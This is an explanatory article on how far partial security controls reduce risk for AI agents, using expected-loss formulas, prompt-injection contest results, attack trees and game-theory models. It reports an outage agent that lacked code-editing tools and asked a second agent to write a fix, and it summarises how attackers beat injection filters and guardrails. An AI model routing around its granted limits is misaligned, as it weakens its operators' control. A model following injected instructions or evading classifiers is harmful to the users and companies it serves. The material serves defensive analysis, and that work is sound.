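# Partial security controls for AI systems and how far they reduce risk

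## What a partial control is and how its coverage is counted

A partial security control is a measure that stops only some attacks or protects only some parts of a system. Examples include spam filters and nearly every safeguard that companies now put around large language models, the text-predicting programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Suppose a company lets an AI assistant read its staff's email and act on it. Outsiders send emails written to make the assistant leak files, and the company installs a filter that stops 90% of them. That figure measures only the share of these emails the filter stops, so the company can't assume it is 90% safer. A blocked sender can write another message, and the assistant probably also reads web pages and shared documents, which the filter doesn't check.

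### Agents, attacks and controls

The assistant in this case is an agent, a language model that uses tools to act, for example to read mail, run code or send messages. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps track of its state between steps and plans sequences of actions. An agent that goes wrong can email bad text to a customer or delete the customer's files, while a plain chatbot can only produce the text.

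Prompt injection, the attack that worries builders of agents most, hides instructions in content that a model reads to make it act against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. Engineers fixed SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by enforcing such a boundary, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection the same way. Attacks by email are a real concern, and *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) cites a vulnerability notice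 that Microsoft issued in 2025 for one against its Copilot assistant.

A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, though usage varies. It is an input meant to make a model drop its own safety rules, and the person typing it is usually the attacker. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how attackers combine the two, using a jailbreak to help an injection get past a developer's safeguards. The US standards agency NIST classified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection in a report on attacks, and the software developer Simon Willison called this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The distinction is useful for counting coverage because a filter on incoming documents can catch injections but does nothing about a jailbreak that a user types into the chat window.

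Such a filter is usually a classifier, a model that labels an input or action as safe or unsafe and is sometimes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes it as a boundary with permitted content on one side. Moving the boundary trades false alarms against missed threats. Anthropic, for example, retrained Fable 5's classifier so that it would trigger on far fewer harmless biology requests. A block rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, since a filter that discarded every email would stop all the hostile ones.

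A structural control, which does not rely on such judgments, is a fixed rule or barrier outside the model. It removes a capability whatever the model decides. David C wants designers to put more of their effort into structural controls, and quotes one simple rule: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the company would let the stranger use.

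The most common structural control on coding agents is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network connections a program can use. In the code editor Zed, the default sandbox prevents the agent from writing outside the project's folders or making network requests. Even if the model follows an injected instruction to do either, the sandbox blocks the action. This control is also partial, because Zed sandboxes only two of its agent's tools, the one that runs commands and the one that fetches web pages. The sandbox doesn't cover extensions, the programmer's own terminal tabs or any external agents running in the editor.

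### Risk, coverage and block rate

Risk, in what follows, means expected loss. Call each complete way for an attacker to reach a harmful result a route. If attackers make *n* attempts by a route each month, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a success costs *c*, then the monthly risk is the sum over all routes *i*:

R = Σ nᵢ × pᵢ × cᵢ

Coverage is the share of cases a control applies to. The block rate is the share of attacks it stops among those it applies to. A filter can have a high block rate and low coverage, or the reverse, and it is often unclear which of the two a single advertised percentage measures.

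NIST's *residual risk* glossary entry defines the term as the portion of risk remaining once security measures are in place, without fixing how to measure it. Measured as expected loss, residual risk is the sum above, recalculated with the control running. The control acts directly on *p*, and only on the routes it covers. But attackers choose *n*, and once they notice the control, they may change it on any route, covered or not. Most of the disagreement about partial controls is about what happens to *n*.

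A block rate also depends on which attacks are counted. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a public contest in which 839 people, who knew in general terms how the defences worked, tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message that its user had not asked for. In the first phase, about 362,000 hostile emails reached the assistant, and the detectors flagged about 183,000, or half. Most of the 362,000 would have failed even without the detectors. About 24,400 did make the assistant send exactly the intended message, and the detectors flagged 21,400 of these, or 88%. Both figures are accurate block rates for the same defences on the same set of emails, but the 88% is the one that bears on risk, because an attack that would have failed anyway does no harm.

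A block rate can also become outdated. The text classifier in the contest caught 60% of the first-phase emails that had triggered the assistant's sending tool, but only 43% of those from the second phase. In that phase, contestants faced stronger defences, including a blocklist against close copies of earlier attacks.

### A share of what?

"90% coverage" has no definite meaning until someone says what the 90% is a share of. Six denominators are in common use for AI systems, and the same control can have very different coverage depending on which one is used.

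Coverage is easiest to count by machine. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes its agent's first sandbox in *Agent Sandboxing*. The sandbox relied on a mechanism in Apple's macOS, and some models did not yet support it. In an office where 70% of developers worked on Macs, it could have covered at most 70% of the machines. Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* explains that the company later built sandboxes for Linux and Windows. Coverage could then reach every machine in the office without any change in what the sandbox stopped on each one.

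An operator of a large service will more naturally count coverage as a share of traffic. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with the models and give feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which drew on the company's own risk report. Some 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. An automated search later flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate test attacks. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The share of traffic covered would be a poor guide to the danger here, because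 it weights every exchange equally. Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied the contractors, and anyone who knew of the gap could have deliberately used it.

Coverage in time has the same weakness. The Next Web also describes a flaw that let a few contractors use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, one of those models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, without the blocking classifiers for biology. A control that fails for two weeks still covers 96% of the year. These contractors got in through the gap itself, so that figure is less reassuring than it would be if attacks arrived evenly through the year.

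Researchers tend to count known types of attack. Chu sorted 116 papers into 28 categories, according to which part of an agent an attack targets and how long it takes to unfold. Seven categories had no published defence, and three of those contained documented attacks. Published defences therefore reach 75% of the categories, but a category counts as reached if anyone has proposed a defence for it. The count covers papers rather than deployed products, one person did the sorting, and a category with a single obscure attack gets the same weight as one that criminals use daily. A more serious problem is that the categories include only attacks people have already thought of. For this reason, David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endlessly many ways.

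The remaining two counts, attempts and attackers, are the ones that security contests report. In the first phase of the email contest, under 1% of 370,724 submissions succeeded from end to end. Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted teams. On the level where contestants had to extract a confidential profit forecast from an assistant running GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that took on the text classifier eventually beat it, and 17% of teams still got through when all the defences were stacked together. The ratio between the submission and team percentages is not meaningful, because the submissions come from every level and every defence and the teams from one level. Nearly all attempts can fail while most attackers succeed, because contestants could keep trying without penalty. Across all levels, the teams that beat the text classifier had made 89 submissions on average before their first success.

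In a later contest, two counts of the same test gave different results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against thirteen models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. The control was whatever resistance each developer had trained into its model.

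| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 99.5% of attack attempts, which made it seventeen times as resistant as Gemini 2.5 Pro by that count. Counted by scenarios, it held in about two out of three, and its lead was less than threefold. The number of broken scenarios can only rise as people keep trying, and Gemini 2.5 Pro drew more attempts (19,600 against 12,000), so part of the difference in scenarios reflects effort. Dziemian and colleagues also gave attackers a full view of the conversation and of the action to aim for, which real attackers seldom have. The two counts differed even more sharply in an earlier contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about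 3%, yet contestants broke every model on every behaviour they targeted.

The right count depends on how the loss arises. If each successful attack causes a small, separate loss, as with fraudulent refunds, the share of attempts blocked is close to what the company needs. The share of attackers who ever get through matters far more when a single success exposes the whole secret, such as a password or an unpublished forecast. In that case, blocking 99.5% of attempts can be poor protection.

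### An assistant with three ways in

In a simple example, a company's AI assistant receives 100 hostile texts a month through three channels. Each text succeeds unless something blocks it, and each success causes one unit of loss, so the expected loss is 100 units a month. The company then adds a filter to one channel, email.

| Channel | Hostile texts a month | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 60 | Filter that blocks 90% |
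| Web pages | 30 | None |
| Shared documents | 10 | None |

The assistant holds private mail, reads text from outsiders and can send messages, a combination that Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Its filter has a block rate of 90% and covers 60% of hostile texts and 33% of channels. If email made up 95% of everything the assistant reads, the company could truthfully announce 95% coverage of traffic.

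Multiplying coverage by block rate gives one estimate of how far the loss falls if attackers carry on as before. There are three views of what the senders of the blocked emails do next and how that affects the loss. In the first, risk falls in proportion, so the filter removes the share of the loss it covers and blocks, and the rest stays the same. In the second, attackers use whatever remains open, so the blocked senders turn to web pages and shared documents and the company gains little. In the third, coverage works by changing what attackers gain, so the loss may fall by more or less than the proportional share, depending on how many attackers still find an attack worth the effort.

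## The view that risk falls in proportion to coverage

People who decide whether a system may run at all are the readiest to defend partial controls. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) draws on experience as Anthropic's deputy security chief to advise other companies about agents. Clinton argues that if a security chief refuses every request for an agent, staff will connect agents anyway, where the company can't see them and usually can't switch them off. Because "waiting for zero risk means waiting forever", Clinton would rather make the risk "legible and bounded" and then knowingly accept what remains.

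David C similarly advises companies to make prompt injection less likely or less harmful, and to distrust vendors who claim to "stop" it. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*, OpenAI says that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Saxe (2025), in *AI security notes 6/27*, wants defenders to treat models that detect prompt injection like their other detection and response tools. Companies run virus scanners and fraud checks knowing that some attacks will get past them, and can still judge them by the losses they prevent.

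The same reasoning applies to the assistant with three channels. Its email filter stops 54 hostile texts a month, which prevents 54 successful attacks. The open web channel doesn't reduce that benefit unless the blocked senders start using it.

The claim that risk falls in exact proportion to coverage comes from a formula that security planners were using long before language models. None of these writers makes that claim.

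### The formula and its assumptions

*Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives a textbook example of this view. In its example, a firm suffers five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each, so it expects to lose €75,000 a year. Antivirus software that blocks 80% of the attacks saves €60,000. The software costs €25,000 a year, so the net gain is €35,000, or 140% of its cost.

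The general form follows from the sum of attempts, chance of success and cost over all routes, R = Σ nᵢ × pᵢ × cᵢ. Suppose a control with block rate *b* covers some of the routes. On each covered route, the chance of success drops from *pᵢ* to (1 − *b*) × *pᵢ*, and nothing else changes. The control then saves *b* times the loss that the covered routes used to cause. Dividing by the total gives

share of risk removed = b × (loss through covered routes ÷ loss through all routes)

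If an attack does the same expected damage whichever route it takes, the damage cancels out of the fraction. Only the covered share of attacks is left:

share of risk removed = coverage × block rate

For the assistant, that is 60% × 90%, or 54%. The filter removes 54 of the 100 units and leaves 46, of which 6 come from email, 30 from web pages and 10 from shared documents.

This result assumes that the mix of attacks stays fixed, so attackers don't respond to the email filter by raising the number of hostile web pages from 30 to 60. It also assumes that blocking one email doesn't change the next one's chance of success, which rules out a sender who learns from failures. Finally, it assumes that each successful attack adds its own harm. If all 60 emails sought the same password, the six that got past the filter would do as much harm as all 60.

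### Weighting coverage by damage

The short version of the formula also fails when some attacks do far more harm than others. Suppose the company keeps its contracts and payroll in the shared documents, and an attack through them does 20 units of harm instead of one.

| Channel | Hostile texts a month | Loss per success | Loss without filter | Loss with email filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 60 | 1 | 60 | 6 |
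| Web pages | 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Shared documents | 10 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | | 290 | 236 |

The email filter still covers 60% of hostile texts and prevents 54 units of expected damage, but the total is now 290 units, so the reduction is about 19%. An equally effective filter on the shared documents would cover only 10% of hostile texts but prevent 180 units, or 62%. Coverage therefore has to mean the share of expected damage that a control applies to, as in the longer version of the formula. By that measure, the email filter covers 21%.

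A company can also reduce the damage an attack does. Clinton estimates this damage quickly by multiplying scope (how much an agent can reach) by severity (how bad the result would be). Anthropic built an agent to help its engineers respond to outages, and let it read system logs, post in the internal chat and draft documents. The worst outcome Clinton's team could construct was a few mildly sensitive log lines in a channel that was already locked down. Limiting what an agent can do in this way lowers *c* for every attack on it, including attacks that a filter would miss.

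But damage figures are often guesses. ENISA reprints an example from the security writer Bruce Schneier in which a company estimates that an embarrassing incident would cost $20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Those figures justify spending $2,000 a year. If the finance chief thinks the cost is only $10 million, the budget halves, and if a vendor finds a study with odds of 1 in 1,000, it grows tenfold.

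The uncertainty affects some decisions more than others. If the company with the assistant knows only that a document attack costs between 5 and 50 units, the email filter could remove anywhere from 9% to 39% of the risk. The filter saves 54 units either way, so the company can decide whether to buy it without a more precise estimate, but it can't say how safe the assistant will be afterwards.

### A price for three controls

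Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, applied this kind of calculation to a working system. They built a service that looks up documents to answer questions, and stocked it with 100,000 lines of made-up names and social security numbers. It ran on a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters. An automated testing tool, Garak, then made 915 attack attempts of five types:

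- 500 direct prompt injections
- 180 attempts to make the model repeat strings that the attacker supplied
- 160 injections hidden in retrieved text
- 50 attempts to extract personal data
- 25 attempts in which a second model wrote prompts to provoke particular failures

To estimate losses in dollars, Moulton and colleagues first estimated each attack type's chance of success as (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* attempts. This rule, from Laplace, avoids treating a control as perfect because it stopped every attempt in a short test. If a control stops all 50 attempts to extract data, the estimated chance of success is 1/52, or about 2%. They also gave each type a range of possible losses, based on published breach costs. For personal data, the range was $5,000 to $500,000, with $50,000 the most likely figure. They then simulated 10,000 trials for each type and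 added up the average losses, so the total is the expected loss from one attack of each type.

The researchers compared three controls. Access control kept the personal data out of the model's reach. Redaction software removed sensitive details from retrieved documents before the documents reached the model. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails checked the model's answers against a set of rules before the user received them.

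| Control | Successful attempts, of 915 | Expected loss | Loss avoided per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 849 | $313,712 | |
| Access control | 166 | $18,966 | $9.83 |
| Redaction | 798 | $134,425 | $5.97 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 854 | $312,256 | $0.05 |

The redaction result shows how much the weighting matters. Redaction reduced successful attempts by only 6% but cut the expected loss by 57%. It stopped all attempts to extract personal data, which made up 5% of the test but 58% of the original loss.

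The guardrails, as configured here, had no measurable benefit. Slightly more attempts succeeded with them than without, and the estimated success rates for the three costliest types didn't change at all. The $1,456 drop in expected loss is therefore random variation in the simulation. A control can even make matters worse, as *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) notes when it proposes comparing expected loss with and without the control. Access control may have made matters slightly worse, since attempts to make the model repeat strings succeeded 146 times with it and 138 times without, though the difference could be chance.

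The returns per dollar should be treated with some caution. Moulton and colleagues assumed that every control costs $30,000, so the ranking reflects only the loss avoided. They modelled access control by making the personal data unavailable to everyone, and did not count the answers that authorised users would have lost as a cost. The AI model was also unusually easy to attack. Without controls, every attempt at the three most costly types of attack succeeded, whereas 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

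The bigger limitation is how the method treats attackers. The study ran the same attack tool once against every configuration, with the same settings. Moulton and colleagues describe this as simulating "dynamic threat conditions", but nobody revised an attack after a control had blocked it. Each type of attack also counts once in the total, whatever control is running, so the mix of attacks never changes. The study illustrates well how to weight coverage by damage, but it can't be evidence that risk falls in proportion to coverage in the real world, because its method assumes that it does.

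### Mistakes and mass attacks

The assumption of a fixed mix is reasonable when nobody is looking for the gaps. *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes an August 2026 post on automatic approval in a coding agent, in which Willison worries more about prompt injection than about an agent doing damage by accident, such as deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database. The assumption suits accidents, because they don't become more likely on web pages when a company starts checking email.

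Random checks on an agent's work fit the formula almost exactly, because an unsafe action is as likely to be reviewed as any other. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of an invented company whose AI system handles 1,644 refunds a day. One in a hundred is unsafe and costs the company $200 if it goes through. Staff review 600 randomly chosen refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. They therefore cover 36% of refunds and stop 31% of the unsafe ones (85% × 600 ÷ 1,644), which cuts the yearly loss from $1.2 million to about $828,000.

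Coverage can shrink even without an attacker if volume grows and staffing doesn't. In the company's pilot, with 300 refunds a day, the same staff could have checked every one. Even with no reviews, the expected loss at that volume was $219,000 a year, within the $300,000 the company was prepared to lose. To stay within that limit at full volume, the company would have to stop 75% of bad refunds, which would take 1,451 reviews a day. A successful pilot is therefore weak evidence that a control is big enough for the full system.

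Srivastava also calculates how much testing it takes to trust a block rate. If staff catch all 59 planted bad refunds, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of refunds like those. But planted cases don't show how people change their behaviour once they know about the checks, so Srivastava models deliberate abuse separately from ordinary errors.

The line between a mistake and an attack is less clear with capable agents, since an agent that lacks one way to finish a task may find another. In November 2025 Anthropic moved its outage agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. The agent had no tool for editing code, but during an incident it worked out the cause and, before any engineer was present, asked a second agent over the internal chat to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Clinton concludes that companies should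 limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on the limits of today's model. A model upgrade alone can open a new route, and the formula's coverage figure, if measured before the upgrade, will then be too high.

Indiscriminate attacks also come close to a fixed mix. Someone who sends a virus to millions of addresses won't redesign it because one firm has bought antivirus software, so ENISA's example is a fair use of the formula. Attacks by AI agents may work similarly for now. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* describes a test in which the security company Tracebit planted decoy credentials containing a short text meant to trigger an attacking model's own safety rules. In a mock company network with ten possible attack paths, agents built on five models completed at least one path in 91% of runs without the text and in 15%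 with it. A company could expect a similar drop as long as attackers kept using models like these. An attacker who knew of the trap might switch to a model stripped of its safety rules, which Tracebit hadn't yet tested.

Mass attacks also change, but more slowly. In *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction*, Stogner and Voicu (2026) criticise ENISA's formula for ignoring how controls lose their effect as threats develop. They would keep it for small projects that need a quick decision or pay for themselves within about two years. For larger projects, they advise recalculating with twice as many attacks or a weaker control to see whether the decision changes. That is sensible for slow decay, but it doesn't cover an attacker who responds to the control within an hour.

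### The argument over bridges

The disagreement about such attackers became public in September 2025, when The Economist's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'* recommended that AI companies learn from bridge builders. It said that Victorian engineers couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron, so they built their bridges far stronger than the calculations required. Software engineers tend to treat a security hole as an error they can eliminate with a fix. Language models choose their output partly at random and will sometimes fail whatever anyone does, so the editorial recommended that developers work with safety margins and error rates. It suggested using a more powerful model than the task needs, limiting how many queries a system accepts from outside, and withholding the most valuable secrets so that a failure does less harm.

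In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) mostly accepted the approach for building software on language models in general but rejected it for security, where he considers 99% a failing grade. Posting as simonw on the forum Hacker News, he explained that an attacker will keep trying variants until one works. Another commenter there, sdenton4, pointed out that bridge builders, by contrast, mostly don't have to plan for deliberate attacks.

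A third commenter, nradov, defended the comparison with ordinary risk management. Large organisations already have to assume that some of their staff work for foreign governments, so they limit each person's access and require approval for anything risky. Willison replied that an employer can train or dismiss someone who keeps falling for phishing emails, but can't hold an AI system accountable in that way. That difference is real, but limiting access works without anyone being accountable.

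Willison's objection is strong when applied to error rates. A company can't use a 1% failure rate measured on a fixed set of attacks to predict how often it will suffer a loss if attackers choose what to send next. The objection is weaker against the editorial's other proposals. Limiting outside queries restricts how many attempts an attacker gets, and withholding secrets reduces the damage a successful attack can do, even when the attacker knows about both measures.

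## The view that attackers use whatever is left open

Willison's objection to the bridge comparison predates the editorial by three years. In September 2022, soon after he coined the term "prompt injection", developers were proposing to screen a model's input with a second model. Willison replied in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) that in security a solution that works 99% of the time "is no good". Companies now sell such screening models as guardrails. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison wrote that the sellers almost always claim to catch "95% of attacks" or something similar, and judged that rate inadequate too.

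### The failing grade

Willison's argument has three premises:

1. A filter that stops 99% of attacks leaves some attacks that work.
2. An attacker will keep looking until one of them gets through.
3. A single success is enough to do the damage, for instance by sending a confidential file to the attacker.

On this view, the filter won't protect the file, because every classifier misses some attacks and one success is enough to expose a secret. The argument depends mostly on the claim that attackers keep looking, since a gap does no harm until someone finds it. If an attacker sends one email and gives up, a filter that catches 99% of attacks has only a 1% chance of failing.

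Many people do give up early. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his AI assistant and make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a short list of rules against acting on instructions in email. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. He credits the AI companies' training with making such attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

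People made an average of three attempts, compared with 89 for the teams that eventually beat the text classifier in the email contest, so the result is weak evidence about persistent attackers. It is better evidence about casual attackers, who are probably more common.

Willison argues that a company shouldn't rely on the filter, but his conclusion leaves open whether the filter reduces losses. A filter that the most determined attackers can beat still stops everyone who gives up sooner. How much this reduces losses depends on who causes them. If a few determined people cause nearly all of the losses, the filter could stop 99% of attempts and hardly reduce the damage.

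Willison (2025) rejects an argument he often hears, that a security fix that works 99% of the time is still worth having because no fix is perfect. His counterexample is SQL injection. Parameterised queries, which keep a user's text separate from the command to the database, stop that attack completely when programmers apply them correctly. A programmer who forgets to use one can fix the mistake and restore full protection. He argues that if the protection were only 99% effective, nothing people do online with such databases would be safe.

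The comparison shows that wanting a complete fix isn't unreasonable. But parameterised queries are also a partial control, because they stop all SQL injection but don't stop a thief who has an administrator's password. Unlike with a prompt filter, an attacker gains nothing by searching for gaps in the part they cover. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, so the comparison doesn't show what a 99% filter is worth to a company in the meantime. Willison himself allowed in 2022 that 95% might be good enough for some applications, and saw little to worry about when a user types something malicious and only that user sees the strange answer.

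### One followed by a million zeros

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Schulhoff, who runs HackAPrompt, an organiser of contests in attacking AI models, puts the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 at one followed by a million zeros. Any of them could be an attack. A guardrail that blocks 99% of them still leaves one followed by 999,998 zeros. In *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, an interview for Lenny's Podcast, Schulhoff calls the remainder "basically infinite" and says that vendors test too few attacks for their 99% to be statistically significant.

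The huge number of possible attacks matters less than it seems to. A pollster can estimate a vote from a sample of a thousand people, and needs hardly any more for a large country than for a small one. Similarly, testing a system on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the attacks it will face would measure its block rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. A commenter on Schulhoff's post pointed out that there are just as many ways to deceive a person, yet people become harder to fool after a few failed attempts.

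Schulhoff's better premise is about how vendors choose the sample. They usually test a guardrail on a fixed set of prompts written to attack other models. An attacker facing the guardrail will write new prompts and learn from the ones that fail. If the new prompts differ from the old ones in ways that affect whether the guardrail stops them, the advertised percentage is weak evidence of how well it will perform. The argument depends on this premise, which researchers can test.

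In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Schulhoff and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated search and a contest with more than 500 participants, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

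Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The success rate of a standard set of fixed attacks was as low as 1%, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

The study is strong evidence that block rates from fixed tests don't carry over to adaptive attackers, but weaker evidence about how often such attackers turn up. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, and they tested whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. They wouldn't call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could beat it within a day. That is a sensible standard for a defence presented as robust, but few people who send hostile emails will go to such trouble. Computing power may not be the main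 obstacle, though. Schulhoff says in the interview that human contestants broke every defence in perhaps 10 to 30 attempts, while the automated methods needed far more.

### Attack trees

An attacker can also go around a filter. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, describes a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. Some branches are alternatives. A thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting through the door or learning the combination. Other branches are steps the attacker must complete together. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must get the owner to say it and be listening at the time.

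A planner can put a cost on each branch and work upwards. Reaching the goal costs as much as the cheapest branch if the branches are alternatives, or the sum of them if the attacker needs every step. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest way in costs $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats. Raising the price of a bribe from $60,000 to $80,000 therefore adds no protection.

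Schneier drew a similar tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. An attacker had much easier ways to read a message than breaking the encryption, such as recording the passphrase as the user typed it. People worried about the length of PGP's keys, but Schneier compared longer keys to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

To steal a file through the company's AI assistant, an attacker needs three things together:

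- a hostile text that reaches the assistant by email, web page or shared document
- an assistant that can read the file
- a way for the assistant to send the file out

The email filter affects one of the three alternatives on the first line. Even if it caught every hostile email, the attacker could still use a web page or a document. Removing the assistant's means of sending data out would stop the theft whichever channel the text came through. Willison considers this means generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. A control's value against this attacker therefore depends on whether any complete route avoids it, and the share of channels it covers is a poor guide to that value.

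Schneier also describes a simpler tree that marks each branch as possible or impossible. On that tree, the filter changes nothing even for email, because an attack that works one time in ten is still possible. Willison's pass-or-fail grading is similar. It shows whether anyone could steal the file, but it can't distinguish a filter that stops 50% of attacks from one that stops 99%.

An attack tree that includes costs can account for a partial control. If the filter stops nine malicious emails in ten, an attacker has to send ten on average for each success, so the email route becomes ten times as expensive. But if an attack through a web page costs only twice as much as one through unfiltered email, the cost of the cheapest attack only doubles. The calculation also depends on a complete tree. Schneier warns that planners may overlook an attack, and the one they miss could be the cheapest.

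### The assistant when every sender switches

Suppose the senders of the 60 hostile emails learn about the filter and move all 60 texts to the other two channels. Each text that gets through still causes one unit of harm.

| Channel | Loss without filter | Loss with filter, senders carry on | Loss with filter, senders switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Web pages | 30 | 30 | 75 |
| Shared documents | 10 | 10 | 25 |
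| Total | 100 | 46 | 100 |

The filter prevents no harm, however the senders divide their texts between web pages and documents, because the company checks neither. It would still block 90% of hostile emails in a test, and its log would show no attacks, which a manager could easily mistake for success.

This is the extreme case, in which every sender is willing and able to switch without losing anything. If half of them switched and the rest kept using their original method, the loss would be 73 units, and the filter would prevent a loss of 27.

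### A contest with one weak point or ten

Game theorists have worked out how a defender fares when a single break-in loses everything. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, review research on Colonel Blotto games, in which two players divide limited budgets among several points and the higher spender wins each point. In the weakest-link version, the defender has to hold every point, while the attacker needs to win only one. Let the defender's budget be *X*, the attacker's *Y* and the number of points *n*. If both play as well as they can, the chance that the defender holds is

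X ÷ (2nY) when X is less than nY, and 1 − nY ÷ (2X) otherwise.

If the attacker and defender have equal budgets, the defender keeps the attacker out with probability 1/2 when there is one weak point and 1/20 when there are ten. With ten weak points, the defender needs ten times the attacker's budget to have even odds.

The attacker does best by spending everything on one point chosen at random. The defender doesn't know which one and has to protect all ten equally, so it can spend only a tenth as much on each. It still wins occasionally because the model lets both sides vary their spending as long as they stay within budget on average. In effect, the defender matches the attacker's spending one time in ten and wins half of those contests, so its chance of winning is 1/20.

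The number of points to defend matters only because one breach loses everything. In the version of the model where each point has its own value and the losses add up, a defender with a budget equal to the attacker's keeps half of the total value on average, whether there is one point or ten.

The formula also shows what a company gains by closing some points completely. The figures below assume ten points at the start and equal budgets.

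| Points closed | Chance of a breach | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | |
| 5 | 90% | 5% |
| 8 | 75% | 21% |
| 9 | 50% | 47% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

Closing five of the ten points removes only about 5% of the risk, and closing the last one removes more than closing the first nine combined. Partial coverage has some value here, unlike when every sender can switch effortlessly, but it reduces risk by far less than the share of points closed.

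These results depend on the strong assumptions that all the points are equally exposed, the higher spender always wins, and any breach is a total loss. The model also assumes that the attacker gains nothing by saving money or spending it on a different victim, so it excludes the possibility that a defence deters the attacker.

### More targets than attackers

Schneier argues that "security" means little until someone asks "Secure from whom?" A company worried about organised crime has to plan for expensive attacks by people who will risk prison, but one worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail. The argument that attackers use whatever is left open applies only to attackers who can exploit the gap, know where it is or can find it, and are patient enough to keep trying.

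*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains why most people never meet an attacker who uses whatever is left open. Most internet users ignore most precautions and still escape regular harm. If everyone had to block every possible attack, blocking all but one would be no better than blocking none, and almost every security measure would be worthless. The article counts two billion users, so even two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers, would be outnumbered 1,000 to one. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attacks requiring effort for each victim reach far fewer people than attacks that can be repeated with almost no effort.

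Schulhoff doubts that guardrails deter attackers, because people in a contest to break them kept going even when a guardrail slowed them down. But an ordinary criminal can choose another victim, and so has less reason to persist than a contestant. Schulhoff also accepts that most companies have little to fear. A chatbot that only answers questions gives an attacker nothing worth stealing, but an assistant that reads and sends email can leak private data.

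Willison predicted that coding agents would suffer a catastrophic security failure in 2026, though he hoped to be proved wrong. When he wrote about them in August of that year, it had not happened. This doesn't show that the agents were secure, but it does count against the idea that someone quickly exploits every gap.

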